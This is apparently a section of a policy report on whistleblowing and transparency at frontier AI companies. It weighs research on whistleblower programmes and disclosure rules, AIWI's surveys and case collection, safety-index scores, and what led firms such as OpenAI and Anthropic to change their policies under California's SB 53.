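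In an earlier draft covering more than 900 companies, one standard deviation greater use of a company's internal whistleblowing system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% lower settlement payments, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018).

These are correlations, and they may arise because well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. If so, forcing a badly run company to install a hotline would achieve less than the correlations suggest. AIWI cites the study in its campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, but Stubben and Welch did not test whether publication helps.

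If AI companies ever publish how many whistleblowing reports they receive, Stubben and Welch's findings suggest that a low number may reflect frightened staff rather than few problems. Totals would also need a breakdown by subject. In Stubben and Welch's data, 54.9% of reports concerned matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 15.7% concerned business integrity, which includes bribery and falsified records. A complaint about lobbying would belong in the second group and could easily go unnoticed in a total.

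Earlier research described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found that companies that lobbied over the SEC's whistleblower programme tended to have weaker internal compliance systems than companies that did not. AI companies have lobbied against whistleblower provisions too, but it is hard to check whether they fit the same pattern because most have not published their policies in full.

### Compulsory disclosure

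Disclosure rules can change behaviour even when the information is already public. The Dodd-Frank Act made listed mining companies include their safety records in their financial reports, although anyone could already look them up on a government website. In a 2017 paper, Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to report to the SEC. They found that the rule reduced safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%, and slightly lowered productivity.

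When critics find that nobody reads an obscure state register, moving a fact to a more prominent place may be enough to change company behaviour. This may work less well for AI companies' safety frameworks than for injury counts, which are hard to manipulate. A safety framework contains promises that the company wrote itself, and readers have to work out whether it kept them.

Political spending may respond less to disclosure rules. In a 2016 study of donations in state elections between 2000 and 2008, Abby Wood and Douglas Spencer found that when states made donations more visible to the public, fewer than one donor per candidate was likely to stop giving. Most of the debate about such rules concerns whether they frighten off ordinary donors, and this result is reassuring on that point. It also suggests that disclosure alone will not lead many donors to stop giving.

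The study looked at individuals who gave to candidates, so it is weak evidence of how technology companies or billionaires who fund super PACs would behave. These larger donors have more to lose from bad publicity, but they also have better lawyers. A donor who dislikes attention can switch to giving to a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its funders, and records of donations to candidates would not show the switch.

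### How far the findings apply to AI companies

| Feature | In the finance and safety studies | At a frontier developer in California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct | Mostly illegal | Often lawful, or lawful depending on the motive |
| Rewards | A share of the penalties in several studies | None under SB 53; available for securities violations and fraud on the federal government |
| What the employee could lose | Mainly a job and some future income | A job and possibly millions of dollars in equity |
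| How outsiders measure misconduct | Accounts, injuries and safety inspections | No public count of hostile subpoenas or restrictive contracts |

The findings should apply best to false reporting by companies. An AI company that files inaccurate lobbying records or misleads investors faces much the same risk as the companies that Berger and Lee studied, because an insider can report a clear violation to a regulator who can punish it. An employee who knows that an AI company lied to win a Pentagon contract might qualify for a reward under the False Claims Act.

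Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose an AI company leaves a $500,000 payment out of its California lobbying report, and a court could fine it another $500,000 if someone exposes the omission. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected penalty is $50,000. If better protection for employees raised that chance by the full 36.9% that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos estimated for safety complaints, to about 13.7%, the expected penalty would rise to about $68,000. That is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

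If the payment was legal, the expected penalty would be zero before and after the change, and the company would have only embarrassment to fear. Embarrassment may be a stronger deterrent than $68,000, but none of these studies measured its effect.

High pay can either discourage AI employees from reporting or make it easier for them. An employee with $2 million in vested equity has much more to lose than a typical safety inspector, but someone who has already sold shares worth that much can afford to be unemployed for a long time. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's result suggests that financial security encourages reporting. If so, contract terms that let a company cancel or freeze equity probably deter AI employees more than the fear of dismissal does. Legislators might get more reports by banning those terms than by raising penalties for retaliation.

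### What AI insiders say and do

AIWI asked employees of frontier AI companies how confident they were that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. According to Ganz and Koch, every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all". They did not say how many people answered, so the figure is very hard to interpret. If 10 randomly chosen employees had all given one of those answers, the true share of all such employees could be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100, it would be at least 97%.

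The respondents were probably not a random sample either, since people who answer a whistleblowing charity's questions are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. Still, California's justice department had warned legislators that it could not do its SB 53 work without new funding.

In a comment that AIWI published, one respondent expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". This kind of retaliation is hard to prove under any statute. A researcher who stops getting invitations to important meetings may never find out why, and a court would struggle to decide whether moving someone to a less interesting project was a punishment.

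AIWI has since designed a second survey with Coventry University, for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. To keep out impostors, it includes questions only an insider should be able to answer. AIWI says it will not compare companies, so the results will not show whether one company's staff feel safer than another's.

AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes 22 cases at AI and large technology companies. Six involve people who gave their names, and AIWI reports that some change at the company followed in all six. For example, Google abandoned a censored search engine for China after Jack Poulson resigned over it, and Microsoft updated some safety features of an image generator after Shane Jones complained publicly.

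The success rate of six out of six may overstate the effect of whistleblowing, because AIWI selected its 22 cases from more than 70 and did not contact the companies. Insiders whose warnings achieved nothing are also less likely to become well known. In some cases, the link between the warning and the outcome is uncertain. AIWI credits Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement with influencing SB 53 in its introduction, but accepts in its fuller account of his case that the direct link to policy is unknown.

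The other 16 cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and in all of them insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. No US whistleblower law clearly protects an AI employee who does this, so these people were relying on secrecy, which was a real risk. One of the cases concerns a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team reportedly built to identify leakers. It could compare news articles with internal documents and messages to find which employees had access to the leaked facts.

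These cases do not prove that AI insiders prefer the press to regulators. AIWI worked from public sources, so it could not have found anyone who wrote to the attorney general and told no one else. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a reporter says that in his experience most sources try internal channels first and approach the media as a last resort, but he would not have heard from people who got a good answer from their manager.

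### Safety and transparency scores

In the 2026 AI Safety Index, the whistleblowing policy scores of five of the largest AI companies ranged from xAI's 1.0 to Anthropic's 5.7 out of 10, with a mean of about 4.5. SB 53 cannot explain a gap that wide, because it imposes the same duties on every large frontier developer. If it had made the companies adopt similar reporting systems, their scores should be close together. Part of the gap probably reflects secrecy, because assessors cannot credit a company for a policy it has not released.

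The number of AI companies that publish their whistleblowing policies has grown slowly. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies in July 2025 why they kept their policies private, xAI said only that its policy applied to xAI employees. It still had not published the policy nearly a year later.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, annually scores AI developers on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the index added new questions and companies. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, while IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose a great deal without a law forcing it to.

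The 2025 edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a test of the law. It would also be a poor measure of how companies treat their critics, because a company could get full marks for describing its models while hiding all its political donations.

No official count of reports under SB 53 is available yet, because California's first annual summaries are due in 2027. No penalty under the Act appears to be public either. The first figures will be hard to interpret, since ten reports to the attorney general could mean that the law made people feel safe enough to come forward, or that it failed to prevent ten problems.

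### What caused AI companies to change

AI companies have changed their behaviour after criticism several times since 2024. The table gives the most likely cause of each change, based mainly on what happened just before it.

| Change | Most likely cause | Other plausible causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI withdraws its exit terms, May 2024 | Press coverage | Staff anger; doubts about whether courts would enforce the terms |
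| OpenAI publishes its reporting policy, October 2024 | Press coverage of insiders' complaints | The complaint to the SEC |
| Anthropic publishes part of its policy, December 2025 | Unclear | SB 53; AIWI's campaign; a wish to look better than rivals |
| OpenAI expands its policy, January 2026 | Probably SB 53, in part | Competition with Anthropic; AIWI's campaign |
| Greg Brockman drops a $25 million political donation, September 2026 | Probably staff pressure | Public backlash |
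| OpenAI supports two state AI bills, 2026 | Unclear | Staff pressure; safety incidents; a belief that regulation was inevitable |
| Anthropic promises to rewrite part of its draft bill, October 2026 | Press coverage of the leaked text | Private objections from Congress |

OpenAI's exit terms are the clearest case. The company backed down within a week of the first news report, although no relevant law had changed. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law permitting those terms stayed the same afterwards, so another company could try something similar.

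OpenAI's later decision to publish its reporting policy also followed bad publicity. In July 2024, according to Transformer, insiders complained that the company's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop such disclosures and published the policy three months later.

OpenAI's January 2026 expansion of its policy is the change most likely to have resulted from SB 53, which took effect that month. But The Information noted that the expansion also followed similar steps by Anthropic. The policy also left out some of the Act's reporting requirements, which OpenAI would probably have included if its main aim had been to comply.

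OpenAI's change of position on regulation is harder to explain. In 2026 it backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Employees told Curi they had helped bring about the change. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. Executives may also have concluded that some regulation was coming and that it was better to shape it than oppose it.

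Employees have reason to exaggerate their influence, but a source close to the Trump administration, who clearly disliked the result, also thought that researchers had "neutered" the company in Washington. That agreement from an opponent makes the employees' account more likely to be right. All three explanations could be true, since executives who already expected regulation would have found it easier to give in to their staff.

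Staff pressure depends more on how hard employees are to replace than on law. The most sought-after AI researchers have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that loses them may fall behind. An accountant who discovers a hidden donation, or a paralegal who objects to a subpoena, is much easier to replace. The employees with the most leverage are therefore people who seldom see how the company treats its critics. Staff pressure also has limits. Curi interpreted OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October 2026 as a signal that the company would tolerate only limited dissent.

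There is little evidence that investors caused any of these changes. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers, which implies that staff had the real leverage. According to AIWI, the investment firm Trillium Asset Management asked Google to have its whistleblowing policies reviewed. Google DeepMind's policy was still private in June 2026. Anthropic's shareholders may have more influence now that the company is listed, but it listed only weeks ago.

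Press coverage explains more of the changes in the table than the law does, but the comparison is biased against the law. Three of the seven changes happened before SB 53 took effect. More importantly, an effective law may prevent harmful practices without leaving anything for journalists to report, such as when a company's lawyers advise against a restrictive contract because it would be illegal.

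Publicity does not always change a company's behaviour either. The press and OpenAI's head of mission alignment criticised the 2025 subpoenas, yet OpenAI defended them and does not appear to have promised to avoid such tactics. This may be because the exit terms had hurt OpenAI's own staff, whom it needed to keep, while the subpoenas went to small nonprofits whose goodwill it did not need.
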